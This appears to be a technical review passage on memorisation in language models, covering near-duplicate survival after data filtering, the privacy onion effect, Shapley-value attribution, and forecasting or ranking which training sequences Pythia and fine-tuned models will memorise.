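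Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-copy test with a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on 210 billion tokens. They chose 1,000 passages that an existing model completed at one checkpoint, then replaced every training sequence that contained any of them. The new model completed 74.4% of the passages. Many were software licences or other boilerplate, which often exists in slightly different versions.

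The existing model, which had trained on the passages, also completed fewer of them at its other checkpoints. Any model retrained on the same data would probably fail to complete some of the passages, so these experiments may slightly overstate the effect of removal.

The share of passages a model can still complete after their removal seems to depend heavily on the kind of text. In *Second-Order Information Matters* (2024), small models had memorised between 15 and 22 of the 128 medical notes or emails chosen for removal. When retrained without those texts, the models reproduced none of them.

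### Why the passages survived

Liu and colleagues looked at six passages that a model still completed after filtering, two for each of the three weaker filters, and found near-copies of all six in the training data. Six is a small sample, but completions also fall sharply as the filters get stronger, which suggests that the remaining near-copies help the model complete such passages.

One passage that survived the exact filter quoted the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution after a short introduction. The filter deletes a window only if all 50 tokens match, including the introduction, so it keeps any page that introduces the same quotation differently. It also keeps near-copies with small changes to the quotation itself. One left out the words "speedy and public", and another lacked a comma and printed "State" in lower case.

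The model still completes other passages because text that shares short stretches of wording with them remains in the training data. One website used the same template for thousands of topics, offering "a selection of articles" related to each topic and repeating its name every few words. On the page about the history of the atomic nucleus, the name interrupts the shared wording before any match reaches 20 tokens. Pages on Sufi texts and the creation of Adam use the same wording, so the model can learn the template from pages like these and copy the topic from the prompt.

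Most of the passages that survived the five-token filter follow a pattern that any competent model can continue. One is a ten times table that starts at "10 x 1 = 10", and several others list the letters of the alphabet. To check this impression, Liu and colleagues tested the surviving passages on two models trained on other data. These models could complete a larger share of the passages that survived stronger filters.

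The model also completed a list of US presidents and their terms of office after this filtering, correctly adding Thomas Jefferson and James Madison with their dates. It could continue the numbering by following a pattern, but it presumably learned the names and dates from pages that worded them differently. Completing the list takes only recall, and Liu and colleagues found no passages completed after filtering that required creative generalisation. The example does show that removing a text from the training data doesn't remove the facts it contains.

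A model can also learn to complete a text from training data that shares no n-gram of a chosen length with it. Researchers showed this by fine-tuning existing models on versions of a new text that had been altered to remove every such overlap. Many of the models could then complete the original, and larger models generally did better. The altered versions still carried information about the text that an n-gram count doesn't detect, so a developer's report of zero overlap is weak evidence that a model learned nothing from a work.

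### How partial copies add up

An altered copy can contribute more than half as much to memorisation as an exact one. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, used a language model to generate 200 sequences of 100 tokens. They inserted 100 of these, each with nine altered copies, into a collection of books and trained existing models on the books for one pass. To make an altered copy, they usually chose tokens at random and replaced each with one of another language model's ten most likely predictions for that position.

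They measured how reliably an attack could distinguish the inserted sequences from the other 100, then found how many exact copies would have produced the same result. For example, if the original and its nine altered copies had the same effect as 6.85 exact copies, each altered copy would count as $(6.85 - 1)/9 = 0.65$ of an exact copy. The table shows the results for the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo.

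| Change to the copy | Value relative to an exact copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.70 |
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.65 |
| Order reversed for 10% of token pairs | 0.53 |
| Paraphrased by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrased by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

In all four models that Shilov and colleagues tested, a copy with 10% of its tokens replaced contributed between 0.60 and 0.65 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, so two such copies contributed more than one exact copy. Paraphrases contributed much less, even though they kept the meaning. Those that shared more runs of four tokens with the original contributed more, so memorisation in these models depended mainly on wording.

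Near-copies are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. On average, passages with about 1,000 exact copies had roughly 4,000 more copies that differed by at most 14 edits. Many come from templates, such as Wikipedia articles about French communes that differ mainly in the name and a few details. Removing every repeated run of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 copies within 20 edits of each passage. These estimates come from a scan of 5% of the collection. The passages were chosen because they were highly repeated, so most text will have far fewer near-copies.

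These experiments always included the original sequence, so they measure how much altered copies add to it. The models that Liu and colleagues retrained had only the altered copies. Still, the results make it plausible that dozens of slightly different quotations of the Sixth Amendment could replace the deleted one.

### Removing the most memorised examples exposes others

Removing some training examples can also expose others that are not near-copies of them. In the image-classifier experiment described earlier, deleting the 5,000 pictures most vulnerable to an attack reduced the attack's success far less than expected, because other pictures became vulnerable. Carlini and colleagues call this the privacy onion effect, because removing one layer of outliers exposes another.

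Carlini and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. Two separate sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed pictures, so measurement noise was negligible. The effect also persisted after they removed duplicates from the dataset. Deleting memorised pictures might have freed capacity for the model to memorise others, so they replaced the deleted pictures with 5,000 unrelated ones that had random labels, which should have used up that capacity. This didn't protect the remaining pictures.

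A small number of related pictures accounted for much of the effect. Carlini and colleagues measured the attack's advantage, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy, on the ten pictures without duplicates that the deletion had exposed most. Deleting all 5,000 pictures had raised the advantage on these ten by an average of 0.38. Deleting only the 25 most influential pictures for each one raised it by 0.22. For pictures with near-duplicates, deleting just one or two of the near-duplicates raised it by an average of 0.42.

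A memorisation ranking is therefore valid only for the training set it was computed on, and updating it during removal doesn't solve the problem. When Carlini and colleagues deleted 100 pictures at a time and recalculated the ranking after each round, the attack succeeded about as often as after a single deletion of 5,000. The top of the ranking was fairly stable, since more than 80% of the pictures deleted in one step were also deleted in the gradual version. A low position is less reliable, because a picture ranked low may become exposed when someone else's data is removed.

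Small tests on language models have shown a similar effect. In *What can we learn from Data Leakage and Unlearning for Law?* (2023), a model unlearned 44 email addresses that it had leaked, then leaked 20 others that had seemed safe. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on text containing email addresses that each appeared only once, and found that removing some people's details could lead a model to memorise other people's.

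Part of the reason is again partial overlap. Borkar and colleagues found 177 addresses that a model began to reveal only some time after training on them. When they repeated the later training without text that overlapped with the names in those addresses, the model no longer revealed 167 of them. Some of the 167 would have disappeared anyway. In a separate test with four addresses, the model revealed them in only 36% of trials when it was trained on fresh data instead. There appears to be no equivalent test of the onion effect on image diffusion models.

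### A passage that occurs twice

Redundancy can make a leave-one-out score misleading even if the experimenter measures it perfectly. Suppose a passage occurs twice in the training data. A model completes it with probability 0.90 after training on both copies, 0.85 after training on one and 0.05 after training on neither.

Leaving out either copy of the passage lowers the probability that the model completes it by 0.05, but leaving out both lowers it by 0.85. A leave-one-out ranking would put both copies near the bottom, although the model could hardly complete the passage without them. The two scores add up to 0.10, less than an eighth of the drop from leaving out both copies.

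Zhang and colleagues trained each model on a random quarter of the data, which reduces the problem when there are only two copies. Most models that lack one copy also lack the other, so each copy would score about 0.61.

### Averaging over subsets with Shapley values

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, gives each copy a share of the credit. *Data Shapley* (2019) applied it to training data. As Liu (2020) notes in *Absolute Shapley Value*, leave-one-out can assign an example a value of zero however important it is. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging the effect of adding an example to every possible subset of the others:

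$$\phi(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{z\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[B(q \mid S \cup \{z\}) - B(q \mid S)\big].$$

Here $D$ contains $n$ training examples, $|S|$ is the number of examples in subset $S$, and $B$ is the quantity measured on the query $q$. The binomial coefficient gives every subset size the same total weight. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) describes an equivalent procedure in which examples are added in random order and each is credited with the change it causes when added.

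If we hold the rest of the data fixed, then half the time a given copy of the passage is added first and raises the probability by 0.80, and half the time it is added second and raises it by 0.05, for an average of 0.425. The averages for the two copies add up to 0.85, which is their joint effect.

Computing Shapley values is impractical for large models. An exact calculation can require a separate model for each of the $2^n$ subsets of $n$ training examples, which is over a billion models for just 30 examples. *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) describes a common shortcut, which is to sample some random orders, add the examples one at a time, and stop when further examples make almost no difference. Even so, if an example's effects range from 0 to 1, the error bound in the 2022 paper requires 738 random orders to estimate the example's value to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Each order requires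 training one model on the examples that come before it and another on those examples plus the example itself, so valuing a single example could take nearly 1,500 training runs. *Local Shapley* (2026) reduces the computation by considering only the training examples relevant to a particular prediction.

Equal credit for identical copies can also be unfair. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) points out that someone who copies a dataset without adding anything would receive half its value. In the two-copy example, a website that reposted an author's passage would get as much credit as the author.

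Shapley values don't predict what happens after a deletion, either. Each copy has a value of 0.425, but deleting one lowers the probability of completion by only 0.05. Treating both copies as a single training unit would reveal the full effect of 0.85 with far less retraining. But the experimenter would first have to find every copy, and the results from Liu and colleagues show that the outcome depends heavily on how a copy is defined.

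## Forecasting memorisation from early checkpoints of the Pythia models

An ordinary training run already produces a lot of information about each example, such as how its loss changes from one pass to the next. Researchers use such signals as substitutes for retraining, which takes more compute. Some signals might also show which examples the model will memorise, early enough to stop the run.

### Forgetting events and early errors

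Much of the early work on training signals used image classifiers. Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted forgetting events, in which a classifier mislabels a training picture that it labelled correctly on the previous pass over the data. In CIFAR-10, about 31% of the pictures had no forgetting events in any of five runs. When Toneva and colleagues gave a random fifth of the pictures new labels, the classifier forgot those pictures most often. The counts from different runs had an average correlation of 0.89, so they mostly reflect the pictures and not chance. The ranking of pictures by forgetting events was a reasonable guide to the final order after 25 of the 200 passes, and stable after 75.

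Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, looked for signals available earlier in training. One is the gradient norm, the length of the gradient from a single example. It limits how much that example can change the loss on any other example in one training step. The other is the error norm, the distance between the classifier's probabilities and the correct answer. Suppose a classifier gives three categories the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the first category is correct, the errors are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the error norm is 0.37. If the third is correct, the error norm is 1.16.

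Paul and colleagues used error norms from early in training to discard half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy. They averaged the norms over about ten runs because norms from a single run worked less well. The original paper also reported good results with gradient norms from untrained networks, but Paul and colleagues withdrew those results because they came from a software bug.

The signals in both papers show how hard an example is to learn, not how much it is memorised, which neither paper was meant to measure. In the experiment with 400 language models, the hardest documents had low memorisation scores because no model learned them. Paul and colleagues compared error norms with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores for 1,015 CIFAR-100 pictures and saw no correlation. This test may be too harsh, because Feldman and Zhang had selected 1,015 pairs of pictures for high memorisation and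 influence. If the comparison used the training pictures from those pairs, it left out all the pictures with low scores.

### One translation run in place of forty

In *Memorisation Cartography*, Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023) tested training signals directly against counterfactual memorisation. For each of five language pairs, they trained 40 translation models, each on a random half of a million sentence pairs, and measured counterfactual memorisation using the probability the models gave to the correct translation. Scores from two separate groups of 20 models had a correlation of 0.94, so the measure was reliable.

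They then trained one more model per language pair on all the data and recorded six signals for each sentence pair:

- the average probability of the correct translation over the whole run
- how much that probability varied
- its value at the end
- the sum of all its drops from one pass to the next
- the probability the model gave to its own translation at the end
- the final probability of the correct translation minus its average over the run

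The average probability correlated at about 0.95 with how well models translated the sentence when they had not trained on it. A model evidently learns early what it could have worked out from other examples. No single signal correlated nearly as strongly with counterfactual memorisation, which depends on performance both with and without the example.

Combining several kinds of information worked better. Dankers and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict the scores from 28 features of the text, such as its length and the rarity of its words. Its predictions correlated with the measured scores at around 0.7, and adding the six signals improved them. A network fitted to English–German data also worked for the other four language pairs.

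The extra run processes as many sentences as one of the 40 models, so it takes about a fortieth of the compute needed to measure the scores directly. However, someone has to train the 40 models at least once to produce the scores the small network learns from. The signals also come from a completed run, so they can replace retraining but can't forecast memorisation before training ends.

### Why Pythia suits forecasting

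Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked whether a developer could forecast which sequences a large model would memorise. They imagined an engineer about to train a model with billions of parameters on data that includes a few sensitive texts. The engineer can use some computation for tests, but far less than the full run would take.

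They studied Pythia, a family of open language models. As Lesci and colleagues describe, it has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data for about 143,000 steps of 1,024 sequences each. The models were trained on those sequences in the same order, and both the order and many checkpoints are public, so a researcher can tell exactly what data any Pythia model had been trained on by any checkpoint. The other open families available in 2023 either used slightly different data for each size or had few or no checkpoints.

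Biderman and colleagues counted a sequence as memorised if it was extractable, meaning that the model, given the first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 by generating the most probable token at each step. They tested only these 64 of each sequence's 2,048 tokens to limit computation. Running a model over its entire training data takes about a third as much computation as training it, so testing seven checkpoints on all the data would have taken more computation than the training.

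### Forecasts from smaller models and earlier checkpoints

Biderman and colleagues predicted that the finished large model would have memorised a sequence if a smaller model or an earlier checkpoint had. Precision is the share of these predictions that were right. Recall is the share of the large model's memorised sequences that they had predicted.

The table shows forecasts for the finished 12-billion-parameter model. The compute column uses the usual estimate that training compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

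| Forecast made from | Share of the 12B model's training compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M model | 0.6% | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| Finished 410M model | 3% | 94.0% | 40.1% |
| Finished 1B model | 8% | 93.1% | 51.2% |
| 12B checkpoint after 23 million sequences | 16% | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| Finished 2.8B model | 23% | 90.9% | 65.8% |
| Finished 6.9B model | 58% | 88.4% | 79.5% |
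| 12B checkpoint after 85 million sequences | 58% | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| 12B checkpoint after 126 million sequences | 86% | 94.3% | 91.6% |

Precision was high in every case, so the large model will very probably memorise a sequence that a small model has memorised. Recall rose above 90% only after most of the training was done. The results were similar for a second set of Pythia models trained on data without duplicates. Requiring twice as many matching tokens lowered the recall of every smaller model.

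For the same compute, a smaller, fully trained model predicted more of the memorised sequences than a partly trained large one. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper calling for more research on how training shapes models, summarise the 2023 results as showing that checkpoints forecast better, but the published figures don't support this. The claim may come from an early draft of the 2023 paper, which overstated the recall of checkpoints because of an error in the analysis.

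### Why low recall matters for privacy

A false alarm may lead the engineer to abandon a cheap test model that was fine, but a miss can lead to an expensive model that leaks someone's medical record. Biderman and colleagues would therefore accept low precision in exchange for high recall, but their rule gives high precision and low recall.

Pythia-12B memorised 1.62% of its training sequences, or about 2.4 million. The fully trained 1B model did not memorise about 1.2 million of these. If the engineer finds that the 1B model has not memorised a sensitive but otherwise typical sequence, the chance that the 12B model will memorise it falls only from 1.62% to 0.80%. With the 70M model, the chance falls only to 1.31%, so finding that the 70M model has not memorised the sequence gives hardly any reassurance.

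A checkpoint also can't have memorised a sequence from data the model hasn't yet trained on. Biderman and colleagues suggested moving sensitive texts to the start of training so that early checkpoints could be tested for memorisation of them. They relied on a finding in *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the models, that a sequence's position in the training data doesn't affect whether the model memorises it. Later studies, including the one by Lesci and colleagues, found that models memorise later data more. Moving a text to the start may therefore reduce the risk of memorisation, but testing it there gives weaker evidence of whether the model would memorise it near the end.

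The 2026 position paper judges the 2023 method insufficient and describes the forecasting problem as still open.

### Splitting each change in loss

The test that Biderman and colleagues used gives only a yes or no, so it can't detect when the model has nearly memorised a sequence. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) instead tracked the loss on individual sequences and worked out what raised or lowered it at each training step.

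AdamW, the training algorithm used for Pythia, changes the parameters by a sum of separate parts. Each sequence in the batch contributes its gradient, with every component divided by its typical recent size. Momentum continues in the direction of earlier steps, and weight decay shrinks all the parameters slightly. Let $\theta_s$ be the parameters at step $s$, $B_s$ the batch, and $\ell(\theta; x)$ the loss on the sequence $x$ being studied. The change in that loss splits exactly into

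$$\ell(\theta_{s+1}; x) - \ell(\theta_s; x) = \sum_{z \in B_s} I_s^{z}(x) + I_s^{\text{momentum}}(x) + I_s^{\text{decay}}(x).$$

If $u_s^{\rho}$ is the part of the update that comes from source $\rho$ (which the algorithm subtracts from the parameters), its contribution is

$$I_s^{\rho}(x) = -\Phi_s(x)^\top u_s^{\rho}, \qquad \Phi_s(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla \ell\big(\theta_s + t(\theta_{s+1} - \theta_s); x\big)\, dt.$$

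$\Phi_s(x)$ is the average gradient of the loss on $x$ along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. The split is exact because the dot product of this average gradient with the parameter change equals the full change in loss, whereas an influence function uses the gradient at a single point.

Each contribution is also a product of three factors:

$$I_s^{\rho}(x) = -\lVert \Phi_s(x) \rVert \, \lVert u_s^{\rho} \rVert \cos\big(\Phi_s(x), u_s^{\rho}\big).$$

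The sensitivity $\lVert \Phi_s(x) \rVert$ measures how strongly the loss on $x$ responds to changes in the parameters. The update size $\lVert u_s^{\rho} \rVert$ measures how far this source moves the parameters. The cosine measures alignment, and is positive if the update lowers the loss on $x$, negative if the update raises the loss, and zero if the update makes no difference.

For the bell curve fitted to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14, the second step of gradient descent moves the mean from 2 to 3. The loss at 1 rises from 0.5 to 2, and its average gradient over the step is 1.5. The point 1 moves the mean by −0.1, which lowers its own loss by 0.15, but the point 14 moves the mean by 1.2, which raises the loss at 1 by 1.8. The points 0, 2 and 3 contribute −0.3, 0 and 0.15, and all five contributions add up to the total rise of 1.5.

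### Approximations for Pythia

The equation is exact, but Eichin and colleagues computed only approximate values for Pythia. The public checkpoints don't include the internal state of the training algorithm, so the researchers left out momentum and estimated the typical gradient sizes from 256 other sequences. At each checkpoint, they simulated one update on a batch from the end of the training data, with the sequences under study added, rather than searching for the steps at which the model had trained on each sequence.

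Eichin and colleagues studied 128 sequences for each model size, in four groups of 32, and filtered out most code and repetitive text. Recited sequences are memorised and occur more than five times in the training data. Recollected sequences are memorised and occur at most five times. The other two groups are controls that the finished model had not memorised, one of sequences with more than five copies and one of sequences with at most five.

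### Why duplicated sequences are overwritten

In Pythia-1B, memorised sequences differed most clearly from controls in how well a sequence's own update aligned with its loss gradient. For most of training, this self-alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, around 0.25 for recollected ones and around 0.18 for controls. Training again on a memorised sequence therefore pushes the model more directly towards reproducing it.

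The rest of the training data affected the two memorised groups differently. From about step 256, updates from other texts had a negative alignment with recited sequences, and it grew stronger as training went on. Weight decay worked against them too. The model was constantly losing its ability to recite these sequences and needed new copies to restore it. For recollected sequences, the average alignment with other texts stayed close to zero. The parameter changes that store them are roughly at right angles to what the rest of the data changes, so a few encounters can be enough. (The bell curve can't show this, because with one parameter every update moves the mean either towards a point or away from it.)

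Much of the overwriting happened in the model's lowest layers, where recited sequences were also most sensitive to change. Eichin and colleagues found that overwriting weakened as models grew, which could help explain why larger models memorise more.

This explains why recited sequences need their copies, but not why some rare sequences end up in directions that other texts don't affect. The low-copy controls also had near-zero alignment with the other data, yet the model didn't memorise them, so avoiding interference is not enough without strong self-alignment. Survivorship bias may also explain part of the pattern, since any rare sequence that the model learned and then forgot would have counted as a control.

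An intervention suggests that the decomposition finds parameters that matter for memorisation. Eichin and colleagues scored each parameter by adding up its contributions to memorisation over the checkpoints up to step 2,000, then set the highest-scoring 0.02% of Pythia-1B's internal parameters to zero in the finished model. The model could then complete almost none of the memorised sequences. With scores from later in training, zeroing 0.002% was enough, and the loss on the control sequences changed by less than 0.1. The intervention identifies parameters that the finished model depends on to complete memorised sequences, but it doesn't test the account of overwriting.

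### Forecasts on Pythia-1B

Eichin and colleagues then used the decomposition to forecast which of the 128 sequences the finished model would memorise. They gave a linear classifier five features from a single checkpoint: the sensitivity, the size of the sequence's own update, and three alignments, with that update, with the other training data and with weight decay. They compared this classifier with one that used only the loss and another that used the loss and all five features. They trained each classifier on five-sixths of the sequences and tested it on the rest. Half the sequences were memorised, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

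Up to step 256, every version of the classifier was right about 67% to 69% of the time. At step 10,000, about 7% of the way through training, the classifier that combined the loss with the five features reached 90.6%, compared with 84.4% for the loss alone and 75.0% for the features alone. The combined classifier peaked at 96.1% at step 40,000. The features therefore help when added to the loss, but are a poor replacement for it.

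The combined classifier improved on the loss alone by more in the largest model tested, Pythia-6.9B. At step 10,000, it was right 88.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the loss alone. Larger models predict all text better, so their loss on ordinary sequences is closer to their loss on memorised ones, which makes it harder to tell the two apart by loss.

With 128 sequences, the advantage over the loss at step 10,000 is eight correct answers in Pythia-1B and fourteen in Pythia-6.9B. The labels are also somewhat unreliable. Eichin and colleagues took their memorised sequences from the list published by Biderman and colleagues, but could not reproduce 10% to 20% of them. They suspect the cause is small numerical differences between computers, which can change the most probable token when two are nearly tied.

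### What the earliest forecasts detect

Some of the early accuracy probably has little to do with memorisation. The loss on recollected sequences had diverged from the loss on the controls by about step 1,000. The models in this experiment made about one and a half passes over their data, so by then they had trained on roughly 1% of it. Even a sequence with five copies scattered at random would have had only about a 5% chance of appearing. Most recollected sequences must therefore have been easier to predict than the controls before the model had trained on them.

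The choice of controls may have widened the gap. Eichin and colleagues took them from the end of the training data, while the memorised sequences could come from anywhere in it. At step 10,000 or 40,000, the model had trained on some of the memorised sequences but may not yet have trained on most of the controls that have few copies in the data. A classifier could then do well partly by detecting which sequences the model had already trained on. Drawing both groups from the same part of the training data would remove this problem.

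Many sequences were also extractable by the time of the forecast. By step 10,000, Pythia-1B correctly predicted over 80% of the tokens in memorised sequences, and by step 40,000 it could complete many of the sequences in full. Recognising these is closer to detection than to forecasting. It could still be useful to an engineer willing to stop the run, but a stricter test would count only the sequences the model couldn't yet complete, a figure Eichin and colleagues don't report.

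### From a balanced sample to a real corpus

Because memorisation is rare in real training data, a classifier with 90.6% accuracy could be wrong about most of the sequences it flags. The overlap between the 1B and 12B models in the 2023 results implies that the 1B model memorised about 0.9% of its sequences. If the classifier is right 90.6% of the time for both memorised and ordinary sequences, then in a random sample of 100,000 it would flag about 815 of the 900 memorised sequences and about 9,300 of the others. Only about one in twelve flagged sequences would be memorised. At 96.1% accuracy, the share would still be less than one in five.

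The actual false-alarm rate could be lower, because half the controls had many copies and were probably harder to tell apart from memorised text than an average sequence. An engineer who cares mainly about recall might accept eleven false alarms for each correct warning if there are only a few thousand sensitive texts to check.

Eichin and colleagues say that computing their features for a whole training set is infeasible, and they left out the 12B model because it required too much computation. They present the forecasts as a check on their explanation of memorisation, not as an alternative to methods that cover a full corpus. The loss is much easier to compute than the features, and it already provides most of the forecasting accuracy in the 1B model.

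### Warnings before memorisation in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning offers a better chance of catching memorisation before it happens, because the datasets are small enough to test every example repeatedly. Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, paused fine-tuning once the median training loss had fallen by 95%. They then looked for examples whose labels still fitted poorly, measured either by the loss or by how well the model's internal representation of the text matched the label. Both measures predicted well which examples the finished model would memorise, before it had memorised them. An adapted version of Biderman and colleagues' method again produced few false alarms but missed many examples. But these models chose from a fixed set of answers, so the result may not carry over to word-for-word reproduction.

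Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 70 billion parameters on up to 5,000 examples for up to eight passes. After each pass, they measured how many runs of four to six tokens the model's continuation shared with the original, in any order. Examples that the model would reproduce exactly after the next pass usually had much higher scores than those it never memorised. Stopping fine-tuning when the average score reached 20% reduced memorisation with little loss of performance. Both methods require starting to train the target model, whereas Borkar and colleagues rank sequences before its fine-tuning starts.

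## Ranking fine-tuning sequences before training starts

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, called the base model, on a smaller and more specialised dataset, such as a company's emails or code. These datasets are often private, and a company that knew which sequences the model would memorise could delete them before training. Borkar and colleagues try to predict these sequences from the text, the base model and the results of one earlier fine-tuning run. The earlier run shows which measurements predict memorisation, and it can use different data or a different model.

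### A million sequences from each of six sources

Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Llama-3.2 1B on six datasets: web pages (FineWeb), books (PG-19), mathematical web pages (OpenWebMath), code (The Stack), chatbot conversations (WildChat) and emails from the energy company Enron. Each run made one pass over a million sequences of 128 tokens. To test extraction, they prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of a sequence and checked whether it reproduced the next 50.

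The base models could already complete some sequences from their original training. Borkar and colleagues left these out when they trained and tested their classifier, because fine-tuning had not caused the memorisation.

They then measured six features of each remaining sequence:

- the size of the text after compression with zlib, a common compression program
- the base model's perplexity on the text
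- how much the loss varies from token to token
- the gradient norm
- the one-step loss drop, meaning how far a single training step on the sequence lowers its own loss
- the one-step loss drop as a share of the starting loss

If $\theta$ are the base model's parameters and $\eta$ is the step size (0.00002), the one-step loss drop for a sequence $x$ is

$$\Delta L(x) = L(\theta; x) - L\big(\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta; x);\, x\big).$$

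$L$ is the loss on the 50 tokens that the model will later have to reproduce. After each measurement, Borkar and colleagues discard the step, so every sequence starts from the same base model. For a very small step, $L$ drops by about $\eta \lVert \nabla L \rVert^2$. Apart from a constant factor, this is the influence formula for an example's effect on itself, without the curvature.

The relative drop corrects for some sequences starting with a higher loss than others. In the bell curve with a mean of 4, a step of size 0.1 on the point 14 lowers its loss from 50 to 40.5, while the same step on the point 2 lowers its loss from 2 to 1.62. The absolute drops are 9.5 and 0.38, but both are 19% of the starting loss. In a language model, the relative drop varies between sequences because the model can fit some more easily than others.

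The classifier combines many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. It was trained on all the memorised sequences from one run and three times as many non-memorised ones, after near-duplicates were removed.

### Ease of learning and compressibility

Borkar and colleagues evaluated the classifier mainly by its ROC-AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen memorised sequence a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The table shows the results for Pythia-1.4B. The loss features are perplexity and token-to-token variation, and the gradient features are the gradient norm and the two versions of the loss drop.

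| Dataset | Share memorised | Compressed size | Loss features | Gradient features | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 0.015% | 0.615 | 0.962 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| PG-19 | 0.053% | 0.603 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| OpenWebMath | 0.31% | 0.738 | 0.927 | 0.950 | 0.983 |
| The Stack | 2.56% | 0.633 | 0.897 | 0.932 | 0.944 |
| WildChat | 4.09% | 0.777 | 0.865 | 0.822 | 0.900 |
| Enron | 4.59% | 0.657 | 0.970 | 0.980 | 0.985 |

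Compressed size is a weak predictor because it depends only on the text. Two passages can be equally repetitive even if the base model has trained on text very like only one of them. In a single pass over the data, a sequence that occurs once also produces only one update, so it matters how much the model can learn from that update. The average relative loss drop was 13 times as large for memorised sequences as for others on FineWeb, but only 1.5 times as large on WildChat.

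In an earlier study, *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about compressibility. They trained a small "student" model to match the predictions of a larger "teacher" and found that compressed size was the strongest predictor of what the student memorised. They did not test gradient features, and they kept text that the base model could already complete, which may have included a lot of highly compressible boilerplate.

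Near-duplicates, which were in the fine-tuning data but excluded from the classifier's data, explain much of the difficulty with WildChat. When Borkar and colleagues restored them, a classifier using only copy counts and compressed size reached an AUC of 0.960, compared with 0.791 for the loss features. Copy counts are therefore worth including when ranking chat logs.

### What the top 1% contains

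A company would want to inspect or delete only a small part of its data. To test this case, Borkar and colleagues ranked a new sample of a million sequences from the same source, including duplicates. They treated the top 1% of the ranking as the sequences predicted to be memorised, and calculated recall and precision at that cutoff. These are the results for Pythia-1.4B, alongside those from ranking by the base model's perplexity alone. Enron is missing because the first run had used all its emails.

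| Dataset | Recall at 1% | Recall at 1%, perplexity alone | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 94.6% | 89.1% | 0.9% |
| PG-19 | 97.9% | 96.4% | 6.1% |
| OpenWebMath | 73.5% | 39.1% | 10.7% |
| The Stack | 32.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| WildChat | 7.2% | 7.3% | 28.2% |

Recall on WildChat is low partly because the top 1% contains only 10,000 conversations. The precision and recall together imply that the model memorised about 39,000 of the million conversations, so even a perfect ranking would have had a recall of about 26%.

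FineWeb has the opposite problem, with excellent recall and very low precision. An AUC of 0.997 means that a memorised sequence outranks 99.7% of the ordinary ones on average. Among a million sequences, that still leaves about 3,000 ordinary ones above it. In the top 0.1% of the ranking, 5.7% of the sequences were memorised, or 57 out of 1,000. Borkar and colleagues point out that this is 380 times the base rate of 0.015%, but it still means that about 94% of the flagged sequences were false alarms. (The recall figures imply that this particular sample had only about 92 memorised sequences, so the improvement over random inspection was nearer 620-fold.)

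False alarms matter little to someone who plans to delete the flagged text, because losing 10,000 web pages out of a million is a small loss if it removes nearly all the memorised ones. False alarms matter more if a person has to read each flagged page.

A perplexity ranking needs no earlier fine-tuning run and did nearly as well as the full classifier on four of the five datasets, which weakens the case for the classifier. The classifier was clearly better only on OpenWebMath, where it also led by a wide margin with Qwen and Llama.

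### Deleting the highest-ranked sequences

To test whether the ranking can reduce memorisation, Borkar and colleagues deleted the top-ranked 10% of the fine-tuning data and fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 1.5B again. As a control, they deleted a random 10% instead. The last column is a rough estimate of the rate we would expect if deleting the sequences only removed them from the count. It assumes the classifier's recall was the same as on the new sample.

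| Dataset | Full data | Random 10% deleted | Top 10% deleted | Expected from absence alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack | 3.72% | 3.65% | 1.87% | 0.6% |
| OpenWebMath | 0.86% | 0.85% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| FineWeb | 0.039% | 0.040% | 0 | below 0.001% |
| PG-19 | 0.072% | 0.067% | 0 | 0.004% |
| WildChat | 4.87% | 4.54% | 2.90% | 3.4% |

Performance changed little. Perplexity on new text from the same source rose by at most 1.6%, and accuracy on five standard tests changed by at most 1.7 percentage points, sometimes improving. Three repetitions on The Stack gave almost identical memorisation rates.

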